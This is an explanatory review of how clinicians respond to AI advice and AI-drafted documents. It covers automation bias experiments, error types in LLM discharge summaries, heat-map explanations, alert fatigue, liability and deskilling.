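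The completed trial also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, some of which the readers had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. If radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the system had not marked them, the rate should have been higher with AI support. The results of the eye-tracking study and MASAI are compatible, because a reader can do worse on the few cancers a system misses and still find more cancers in total. But a subgroup in which the system misses many cancers could not be identified from the total.

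Software that marked suspicious spots during colonoscopy also helped doctors in a trial of 685 patients. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that AI assistance improved diagnosis at every level of training, with the largest gains among clinicians who were not dermatologists. Less specialised clinicians were also more likely to follow wrong advice in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, so those who benefit most from a good system may also be the most likely to be misled when its accuracy declines.

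An early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found no significant benefit from giving physicians access to GPT-4. Physicians' median score on written cases was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model scored 92% on its own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work suggesting larger gains when physicians have training or when the model is used collaboratively. It also reports a sign of overreliance in its own simulated consultations.

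### How much of a decline reaches decisions?

These experiments make it possible to estimate what happens to clinicians' decisions when a system becomes less accurate for one subgroup. Let p be the share of patients for whom the system is right. Let R be the clinician's accuracy when the system is right, and W the clinician's accuracy when it is wrong. Then:

clinician's accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × W = W + p × (R − W)

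The difference R − W is the pass-through, the share of a decline in the system's accuracy that carries over to clinicians' decisions. With a pass-through of 60 percentage points, every 10-point fall in the system's accuracy lowers the clinician's accuracy by 6 points. A clinician who copied every output would have a pass-through of 100 points. One who ignored the system would have a pass-through of zero, as long as the cases the system got wrong were no harder than the others.

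Suppose that a mammography system is right for 95% of patients overall but its accuracy falls to 75% in one subgroup. With the rates that Dratsch and colleagues measured for inexperienced radiologists, the calculation is:

- At 95%: 0.95 × 79.7 + 0.05 × 19.8 = 76.7% of ratings correct.
- At 75%: 0.75 × 79.7 + 0.25 × 19.8 = 64.7% correct.

The subgroup's ratings become 12 points less accurate. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy falls by about 7 points, from 80.5% to 73.1%. Their experience offsets more of the system's decline, but their accuracy still falls by more than a third as much as the system's.

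The same calculation for the other experiments gives the figures below. (For Gaube and colleagues, R is the estimated accuracy with wrong advice plus the difference they report between right and wrong advice.)

| Clinicians | Wrong advice in the test | R | W | Pass-through (points) | Fall in accuracy when p falls by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, inexperienced | 12 of 40 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 | 12.0 |
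| Dratsch, moderately experienced | 12 of 40 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 | 11.3 |
| Dratsch, most experienced | 12 of 40 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 | 7.4 |
| Gaube, radiologists | 2 of 8 | 90.5% | 50.4% | 40.1 | 8.0 |
| Gaube, other physicians | 2 of 8 | 75.3% | 37.8% | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Choudhury, mostly nurses | 11 of 21 | 83.5% | 50.0% | 33.5 | 6.7 |
| Küper, dermatologists | 5 of 24 | 70.5% | 43.9% | 26.5 | 5.3 |

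This illustration is based on laboratory rates and does not predict what would happen in a particular hospital. The table also does not show, for example, that nurses resist bad advice better than radiologists do, because the tasks differ too much. Choosing one of several BI-RADS categories is harder than accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

Some of the pass-through figures are probably too high because they include differences in case difficulty. Subtracting the 16 points that existed before the dermatologists saw any advice reduces their pass-through to about 10 points, so a 20-point decline in the system's accuracy would lower theirs by 2 points instead of 5. The mammography experiment can't be corrected this way because it had no unaided readings.

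A low pass-through is desirable only if clinicians still benefit from correct advice. The most experienced radiologists had a lower pass-through because they made fewer mistakes when the system was wrong, without losing accuracy when it was right. The dermatologists' pass-through was low partly because they ignored correct advice, so their patients missed most of the benefit.

Correct advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by 3.1 points from baseline and wrong advice lowered it by 7.1, so the two effects cancel out when the system is right about 69% of the time. At its 79% accuracy in the experiment, the system helped slightly. If it were 60% accurate for one subgroup and the dermatologists responded in the same way, their accuracy for that subgroup would be about 1 point lower than with no system. Harada and colleagues cite earlier research in which automation with a reliability below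 70% could make performance worse, which is close to the 69% estimated here.

### How well do laboratory rates apply to practice?

Studies that use written cases and online images probably overestimate how often clinicians follow wrong advice. No patient is harmed if a participant is careless, and the physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study expected to finish eight X-rays and a questionnaire in 10 to 15 minutes. Participants could also check the advice only against the material on the screen. They couldn't notice a sign on the patient's body, such as the dialysis catheter that the nurse Adam Hart saw.

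The samples may also make the estimates too high. In Gaube and colleagues' study, 72% of the participants were between 25 and 34, and less experienced clinicians were more susceptible in several of the experiments. The researchers also made sure that the wrong advice was plausible, whereas real systems sometimes make absurd mistakes that anyone would catch.

The effect of the high error rates is harder to judge. Sánchez notes that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a mammography system in clinical use would make, and concludes that the experiment shows susceptibility to wrong advice but does not measure how large it is in routine screening. But frequent errors should make people more cautious. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct outputs in a row may be less prepared for a wrong one than a participant who has just seen several, in which case the laboratory figures would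 understate how often clinicians follow wrong advice.

Most of Stanford's deterioration alerts were false, so staff there may have become quicker to dismiss all alerts, including correct ones. An acceptance rate measured with a mostly accurate image reader is therefore weak evidence of how nurses respond to an early warning score.

Figures from real practice are scarce. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and with anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding. This acceptance rate is well below those in most of the experiments, perhaps because a doctor can look at the tracing and already knows that the software is often wrong.

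The pass-through calculation also assumes that R and W stay the same when the system declines. Clinicians who noticed the decline would probably check more carefully, which would raise W. This could happen if the system became worse for everyone, but it is much less likely if the decline affected only a small subgroup, because each clinician would see too few of the additional errors to change their habits. None of the experiments in the table tested this directly, because they spread the wrong advice across cases. A trial of a deliberately biased model would concentrate it in one group of patients.

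## Which errors do clinicians miss, and do explanations help?

The average rate at which clinicians follow wrong advice combines errors that nearly all of them notice with errors that hardly any do. Any clinician will reject a suggestion of ovarian cancer in a man who has never had ovaries. A plausible error is a wrong output that fits what the clinician expects, so clinicians can detect it only by checking other evidence. If a system's errors for one subgroup are mostly plausible, clinicians will catch fewer of them than the average rate suggests.

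### An invented allergy and a wrong expansion

Suppose a language model drafts a discharge summary for a patient with chest pain and makes two mistakes. It adds a penicillin allergy that nobody recorded. It also expands "history of PE" in a doctor's note to "history of pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung), when the doctor meant pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

The clinician who reviews the draft has a good chance of catching the allergy error, because staff routinely ask about allergies and list them separately in the record, where she can check them quickly. The wrong expansion of "PE" is harder to catch because a past clot fits a patient with chest pain. If she checks the original note, she will find the letters "PE", which seem to confirm the draft. She would have to find an old scan or ask the colleague who wrote the note to discover the error. The supposed history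 of clots could affect whether the patient gets blood thinners.

A randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department found a similar contrast. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial, which is available as a medRxiv preprint. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge papers that staff assembled from standard templates or that a language model drafted on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covers 117 children, 58 of whom had model-drafted papers.

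Clinicians removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of its 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations (27%). Of the 20 errors of these two kinds that remained, 16 were therefore wrong expansions. These are small numbers, but chance is an unlikely explanation for such a large difference. If each error counts as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 62% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for expansions. (Errors in the same draft are probably not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.)

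The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but most of the wrong expansions remained.

The errors seem to have done little harm. None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy rated as seriously consequential, although finding none in the 58 that began as AI drafts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Families in both groups understood the discharge information about equally well (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). This outcome measured whether their understanding matched the record, so a family that correctly remembered a wrong expansion would presumably have counted as understanding. The trial took place at one hospital, did not follow the children's long-term health, and lost nearly a quarter of its randomised participants before the analysis.

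### Good wording and the cost of checking

Readers often take clumsy writing as a sign of careless thinking, but language models write fluently even when they are wrong. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which acute care physicians, persuaded by well-written research summaries, said they would act on entirely fabricated claims. The trial recorded only what physicians said they would do, but it suggests that medical training gives limited protection against false claims that are well written.

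AI-drafted text about individual patients has a similar problem. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," the computer scientist Sarah Preum says in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). She and her colleagues analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations from a patient portal, where patients write to their doctors. AI-drafted replies often missed clinical context. They also contained errors and unnecessary details, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

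Unnecessary details, even true ones, give clinicians more to check. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that drafted replies were generally longer than those clinicians wrote themselves, and that clinicians in live pilots had to edit nearly all of the drafts before sending them. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden.

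Physicians may have little time to check AI-drafted summaries. In a Stanford pilot, eleven hospital physicians received AI-drafted summaries of their patients' stays and could choose whether to use them. They saved an average of 2.9 minutes per discharge summary, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. If finding the evidence for one statement in the record takes 30 seconds, checking six statements uses up all the time saved.

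A physician who wants to save time therefore has to choose which statements to check, and will naturally choose those that look doubtful. She would check an allergy she has never heard of, but she has no reason to single out a wrongly expanded abbreviation that fits the patient.

### What the draft leaves out

When a draft leaves out a finding, it contains no sentence about it for a clinician to doubt. The clinician can notice the omission only by remembering the finding or rereading the record.

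Omissions are common. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, examined summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of GPT-4's summaries, 47% omitted clinically relevant information, 42% contained invented information and 10% contained inaccuracies. Only 33% had no error of any kind. (GPT-4 is an old model by now. The even older GPT-3.5 managed 10%.)

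Invented and inaccurate statements were most common in the care plan, while omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the account of why the patient had come. The doctor who examined the patient might notice from memory that a finding is missing, but a colleague who takes over the case and signs the summary would be much less likely to.

In the Stanford pilot, which used the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. The researchers concluded that physicians could identify the omissions during review and that the omissions did not alter immediate care decisions.

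The pilot is only weak evidence that review catches omissions. The physicians who used the drafts also reported the errors, so the 25% includes only omissions they noticed, and their feedback can't show how many they missed. The higher figure in San Francisco doesn't settle this either, because the models and documents were different.

Neither evaluation found much potential for serious harm. The San Francisco errors averaged 0.57 on a harm scale that goes up to 7, and only three scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more. The Stanford physicians rated 88% of summaries as having no potential for harm. But several Stanford drafts did not fully convey that the diagnosis was uncertain or that doctors were considering another one, and these omissions could affect later care. For example, if the summary says "pneumonia" but omits that the hospital team was also considering heart failure,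 a family doctor may not think of heart failure when the antibiotics fail.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In simulations, physicians used AI drafts to answer patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it, according to Raj Ratwani, who directs a centre for human factors research at the American hospital group MedStar Health (Healthcare Innovation, *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, 2026).

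The 75% is close to the 73% of wrong expansions that clinicians missed in the discharge trial, but in that trial they missed only 18% of unsupported additions. The 75% probably depends a lot on which errors the researchers planted, so it would be a mistake to apply it to every drafted reply. There is also no comparison with replies that physicians write from scratch, which contain mistakes too.

Ratwani's explanation is that people are generally poor at vigilance tasks, in which they watch for something that seldom happens. Psychologists have found that when people search images for something, such as weapons in X-rays of luggage, they miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rarer. This is known as the prevalence effect. Two likely reasons are that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before deciding they have found something.

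A hypothetical example shows why readers demand stronger evidence when errors are rare. A clinician reads 1,000 statements in drafted summaries. Wrong statements seem odd to her 60% of the time, and correct ones 5% of the time. She checks every statement that seems odd.

| Share of statements that are wrong | Wrong and seem odd | Correct but seem odd | Share of her checks that find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
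| 30% | 180 | 35 | 84% |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 1% | 6 | 50 | 11% |

The clinician is equally good at telling wrong statements from correct ones in every row. But when 1% of statements are wrong, about eight out of nine of her checks find no error. If each check takes a minute, she spends about nine minutes per error found, compared with just over one minute when 30% are wrong.

She may respond by checking only the statements that seem very odd. Suppose these include 20% of the wrong statements and 0.5% of the correct ones. With 10 wrong statements in 1,000, she now checks seven statements instead of 56 and finds errors in two of them. Each check is more likely to find an error, but she misses eight of the ten errors instead of four.

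Patients still benefit overall from the more accurate system, even if clinicians miss a larger share of its errors. If 30% of a system's statements are wrong and a clinician misses 40% of the errors, 12% of all statements remain wrong after her review. If 1% are wrong and she misses 80% of the errors, only 0.8% remain wrong.

Problems arise when errors are rare overall but common in one subgroup. Suppose 10% of statements are wrong for patients who need an interpreter, but these patients are too few to change the overall rate much. More than half of the statements that seem odd to the clinician in their summaries are wrong. But because she formed her habits on all her patients, she checks only statements that seem very odd and misses 80% of the errors. That leaves 8% of the subgroup's statements wrong, compared with 4% if she had stayed as suspicious as she was earlier.

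The size of this effect with real drafts is unclear, because experiments usually contain a much larger share of errors than clinicians see on a ward.

### A model biased against one group

Many developers and regulators hope explanations will help clinicians notice when a system is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

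*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) each were to be the cause.

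Each participant first judged two patients without help, and their baseline accuracy was about 73%. They then judged six more patients with the help of an AI model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate for three of these patients and deliberately biased for the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. Half of the participants saw only the predictions. The others also saw a heat map, a coloured layer over the X-ray that marked the areas that most influenced the prediction.

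University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives most of the results. The table adds the changes to the baseline of 73%:

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | about 64% (about −9 points) |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant. This does not rule out a benefit, but even if the 2.3 points were real, clinicians would still have done much better with no model.

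A biased model can also look beneficial in a hospital's overall results. Suppose that a tenth of patients are 80 or older, that the model is biased only for them, and that clinicians respond as they did in the experiment without heat maps. Accuracy would rise by 2.9 points for patients under 80 and fall by 11.3 points for the older patients, who would have been better off without the system. The hospital's average accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points.

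This example probably overstates the harm to the oldest patients. Some people over 80 with respiratory failure do have pneumonia, and a model that always suggests pneumonia will be right about them. The experiment also has the same limits as other studies that use written cases and frequent errors. Each participant saw only three biased predictions, so the experiment could not test whether clinicians eventually learn that a model is unreliable for older patients.

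### What a heat map can and cannot show

One simple way to make a heat map is to cover each part of an X-ray in turn and see how much the prediction changes. If covering the lower left lung reduces the predicted likelihood of pneumonia from 80% to 30%, that area gets a bright colour. If covering the shoulder changes nothing, the shoulder stays dark.

The bright patch on the heat map shows the clinician that the lower left lung mattered to the model's output, but not how the model interpreted the shadow there. Pneumonia can cause such a shadow, but so can fluid from heart failure. A model that mistakes the fluid for pneumonia will produce a heat map that is bright in the same place as that of a model that correctly recognises pneumonia. The map may even make the error more convincing, because it draws her attention to a real abnormality in a plausible place for pneumonia.

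In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, one biased model relied on age, and its heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density, which is weak evidence of whether the lungs are infected. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

To use such a map, a clinician must understand that the colours mark influence on the prediction rather than signs of disease. She must also notice that the bright areas lie outside the lungs, and realise that bone density is related to age. Then she has to conclude that the prediction is unreliable, rather than suppose that the model has found a subtle sign that doctors overlook. That conclusion is especially difficult to reach if she has heard that AI can detect things people can't see.

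Even a clinician who notices a poor explanation may not reject the advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, cite an experiment in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation did not seem to matter. The participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was good.

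### Do clinicians look at explanations when advice is dangerous?

Nagendran and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked while treating simulated patients with sepsis. Each physician examined a mannequin, its vital signs and a paper chart, then chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Next, a bedside screen showed a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, with four explanations. The physician could then keep or change the doses. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were dangerously high or low.

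The physicians noticed the unsafe advice. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times per unsafe case and 704 times per safe one (P = 0.002). Their final doses of the blood pressure drug differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones. For fluid, the differences were similar, at 155 millilitres per hour with unsafe advice and 171 with safe advice.

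The explanations do not seem to account for the physicians' caution. Physicians looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, which was not a significant difference. The researchers attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself. A physician who knows roughly what dose a patient needs can see that a recommendation is far too high without reading the explanation.

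This is weak evidence against explanations. The sample was too small to rule out that physicians consult explanations more when advice is unsafe, and the measured rise of about a quarter is not trivial. Each patient's explanations were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them more closely would have given physicians little help in telling the two apart.

The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, so they were hardly plausible errors. Clinicians might have paid less attention to a recommendation that was only somewhat too high, and agreed with it more often.

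The physicians rated the explanations as fairly useful, at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they looked at each explanation. A hospital that asks clinicians whether they like a system's explanations may therefore learn little about whether they use them.

### Explanations that did help

Some experiments have found that explanations improve accuracy. One is *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study of remote screening for a bacterial throat infection, but all the advice in it was correct. An explanation that only made clinicians more willing to agree would have raised their accuracy in this study, and would have lowered it if the advice had been wrong. An experiment has to include both correct and incorrect advice to show that an explanation helps clinicians judge advice.

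The kind of explanation also seems to matter. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image readings. Heat maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions and on automation bias was less clear. In several studies, both results on objective measures and clinicians' opinions were better when explanations showed similar past cases or named the clinical features behind a prediction, such as an irregular border on a skin lesion.

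A plausible reason for this difference is that clinicians can test these explanations themselves, by comparing a past case with the patient or looking for an irregular border. If a model relied on age, the cases it treated as most similar might be X-rays of other old people with various illnesses, and a clinician could notice that they had little else in common with her patient.

But Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, and an association across several studies does not establish that one kind of explanation works better than another. Clinicians also do not necessarily find past cases useful. One of Nagendran and colleagues' four explanations showed the three training cases that most influenced the recommendation, and physicians rated its usefulness 1.4 out of 4, by far the lowest rating.

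For drafted text, the most useful explanation may be a link from each statement to its source in the patient's record. How much this helps depends on the error:

| Error in the draft | What the clinician finds when she looks for the source |
|---|---|
| An invented allergy | No entry that supports it |
| A wrong expansion of "PE" | The letters "PE", which fit both meanings |
| An omitted finding | Nothing, because the draft has no statement to link |

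Stanford's tool adds citations of this kind to reduce invented content, which physicians reported in 2 of 100 summaries. The tool also checks each draft against the patient's notes before sending it, so the pilot cannot show how much the citations contributed. The most common errors physicians reported were omissions, which citations could not have exposed. To catch omissions, a clinician would need a list of abnormal findings that are in the record but missing from the draft. The software could also leave ambiguous abbreviations as written and ask the clinician what they mean.

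## How does review of each patient become a formality, and what keeps it effective?

A clinician who calls the colleague who wrote "PE" can correct the draft in a minute or two. Whether she calls depends largely on what else she has to review that day. Ceremonial review is a clinician's sign-off that the hospital records as a check but that would rarely change a wrong output. Even careful clinicians can fall into it, because each step towards it is reasonable on its own.

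### How a check turns into a click

The table shows an invented day of outputs for a hospital physician with 16 patients, with guesses at how long she would need to check each output against other evidence.

| Output | Number | Minutes per check | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart summary | 16 | 3 | 48 |
| Medication alert | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Deterioration alert | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Drafted discharge summary | 4 | 8 | 32 |
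| All | 65 | | 170 |

Checking every output would take the clinician nearly three hours. If she can spare only one hour and spends 50 minutes of it at the bedside responding to deterioration alerts, she has ten minutes left for the other 60 outputs, or ten seconds each.

1. At first she checks as much as she can. If 3% of the outputs are wrong, she meets about two errors a day, so nearly all her checks find nothing.
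2. She starts to check only the outputs that look odd.
3. Accepting an output takes one click. To reject one, she has to open the record, find the evidence and write down her reasons, which might take four minutes.
4. The software records her name and the time. The entry looks the same whether she spent two seconds or ten minutes.
5. A manager who asks whether clinicians review the outputs finds that they reviewed all of them. The next staffing plan then assumes that review takes ten seconds.

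Real figures are close to this. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where alerts interrupted clinicians caring for inpatients 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of their time, or just under five seconds per alert. At one minute each, the alerts would have taken 885 hours, a full month's work for five or six people. Five seconds is too short to look up a patient's kidney function, but it is enough to dismiss a repeat of an alert that the clinician answered an hour ago, so the figure does not prove that anyone was careless.

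AHRQ describes the wider change as a shift from making decisions to reviewing AI output, with a side effect on memory. People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. A doctor who lets an AI scribe write her notes may therefore remember less about the patient and be less likely to notice an omission.

### Routine dismissal and routine acceptance

The usual problem with medication alerts is that clinicians dismiss them. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined studies of alerts about possible drug interactions and estimated that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Their preprint, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, has not been peer reviewed.

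Many of those overrides were correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. In most of them, reviewers judged whether the overrides were justified. The table gives the lowest and highest figures from individual studies.

| Alert about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63% to 100% |
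| Drug interaction | 56% to 96% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |
| Dose in kidney disease | 74% to 97% | 27% to 88% |

The range for drug interactions is so wide that it probably reflects differences in reviewers' standards as well as in clinicians' behaviour. In two intensive care studies from overlapping periods, reviewers judged 0% and 82% of these overrides appropriate. Only five of the 23 studies looked at whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients, and all five reported more adverse drug effects.

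Clinicians have good reason to distrust many alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* reports that reviewers found only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the proportion of relevant alerts may be higher across all drugs.

A high override rate therefore does not by itself show that review is poor. Suppose that 7 of 100 alerts are relevant. A clinician who reads each one carefully acts on those 7 and overrides the other 93. Another who acts on 7 at random has the same override rate, but will usually miss all or nearly all of the relevant alerts.

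Acceptance rates have the same weakness. If image-reading software is right about 95 of 100 scans, a perfect reviewer accepts 95 of its findings and someone who never looks at the scans accepts 100. Clinicians who routinely dismiss the output and those who routinely accept it are failing in the same way, because their response no longer depends on whether the output is right. Dismissing everything loses the benefit of the system, while accepting everything passes all its errors on to patients.

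The two habits may also reinforce themselves. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding automatic, so clinicians overlook the alerts that could prevent harm. In a British study cited by *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports. It also measured everything at one point in time, so busier wards could explain both the alerts and the overrides.

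Prescribers can still consider alerts carefully. One hospital system warned them when a patient had a gene variant that slows the breakdown of certain painkillers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that they accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). The counts work out to acceptance rates of 40% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and 96% for those who had not. Prescribers seem to have weighed the warning against what they knew of the patient, although the counts cannot show whether having taken such a painkiller without problems was a good enough reason to ignore it.

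### Does review move responsibility to doctors?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, give the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after examining it by ultrasound. An AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the finding, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right.

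They use this case to question the policy, recommended by regulators and the World Health Organization, that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The policy assumes that a clinician can care for patients and also reliably find errors in complex systems whose workings she cannot see. They consider this assumption fragile because clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. Yet the policy makes clinicians the final guarantors of safety, which moves responsibility from developers to the doctors who use the system.

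Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that human vigilance is unreliable, so safety plans should not rely on it too heavily, and they propose designs that would make it more effective. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, calls the burden this vigilance places on physicians "almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

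Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) add in *Who's really in the loop?* that a reviewer who sees one patient at a time may not recognise harm that falls on people with a particular combination of characteristics. They want the institutions that design and deploy the systems to carry the liability, and affected communities to have the power to suspend a harmful system. They also point out that in many poorer countries clinicians have so many patients that requiring constant human review is unrealistic and may even increase the risk.

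The experiments on wrong advice strongly support the claim about vigilance. The claim about responsibility is harder to test. A developer who can rely on doctors to catch errors has less reason to fix those errors. However, *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* notes that developers can still be liable for a flawed system, and hospitals can be liable for deploying an unsafe one or failing to train staff.

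Defenders of review reply that clinicians know things the system doesn't, because they can interpret data in context, keep track of the patient's situation and draw on experience. The evidence supports this for errors that leave a sign clinicians can notice. The nurse Adam Hart saw a dialysis catheter, clinicians removed most of the unsupported additions from discharge drafts, and intensive care physicians moved away from dangerous doses.

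Clinicians who can overrule a system's wrong output can also overrule its correct output. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment kept a wrong answer despite correct advice far more often than they abandoned a correct one. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone does better on some complex reasoning tasks than people with access to the same AI, though these tasks do not reflect the full range of clinical work. Clinicians' extra knowledge is a good reason to let them overrule the system, but it does not justify assuming that they have caught its errors.

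### What jurors punish

Fear of being sued can affect how a clinician responds to a system. A team led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University tested how potential jurors judge a radiologist who misses a brain bleed on a CT scan.

The first experiment, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), had more than 1,300 participants. The second, in 2026, had 282. In its scenario, a 50-year-old patient had signs of a stroke, and an AI system correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient then received a drug that dissolves clots, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible brain damage. About half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the system flagged it. The others read that he had looked at it before seeing the system's result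 and again afterwards. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of the 142 participants told of one reading sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 told of two.

| What participants read | Experiment | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | First | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | First | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | First | 33% |
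| AI found the bleed | First | nearly 75% |
| AI found the bleed, one reading | Second | 75% |
| AI found the bleed, two readings | Second | 53% |

The difference between one and two readings is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A radiologist who makes an error is in a better legal position if she agreed with the system than if she overruled it. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," says Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Suppose a radiologist believes that 100 flagged scans are normal, and she is right about 98 of them. Ordering a further scan for all 100 patients protects her against two possible lawsuits, but it puts 98 healthy patients through worry and needless tests.

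The experiments provide little evidence about actual verdicts, since participants read a short account online and did not hear witnesses or argue with other jurors. Both experiments also concerned a missed disease and not a patient harmed by a false alarm, so it is unclear whether jurors would punish a doctor for following bad advice.

In the second experiment, jurors gave the radiologist credit for reading the scan twice, even though that radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same injury. A hospital could respond by asking radiologists to record two readings, but if it gave them no extra time, the second entry would become another formality.

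### Does the clinician keep the skill?

To catch an error, a clinician has to be able to do the task without the system. A 2025 colonoscopy study raised the concern that this ability fades. Sánchez reports that after doctors began to use AI routinely, the share of their unassisted examinations in which they found an adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study compared examinations before and after the change, so another change over the same period, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could explain some or all of the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

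*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of these effects in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

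| Doctors | Before | With the system | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps with the system and did not fall below their starting level without it. (They did not clearly improve either. In the last phase their patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, in which polyps were rarer. After adjustment for such differences, almost nothing remained of the apparent gain.)

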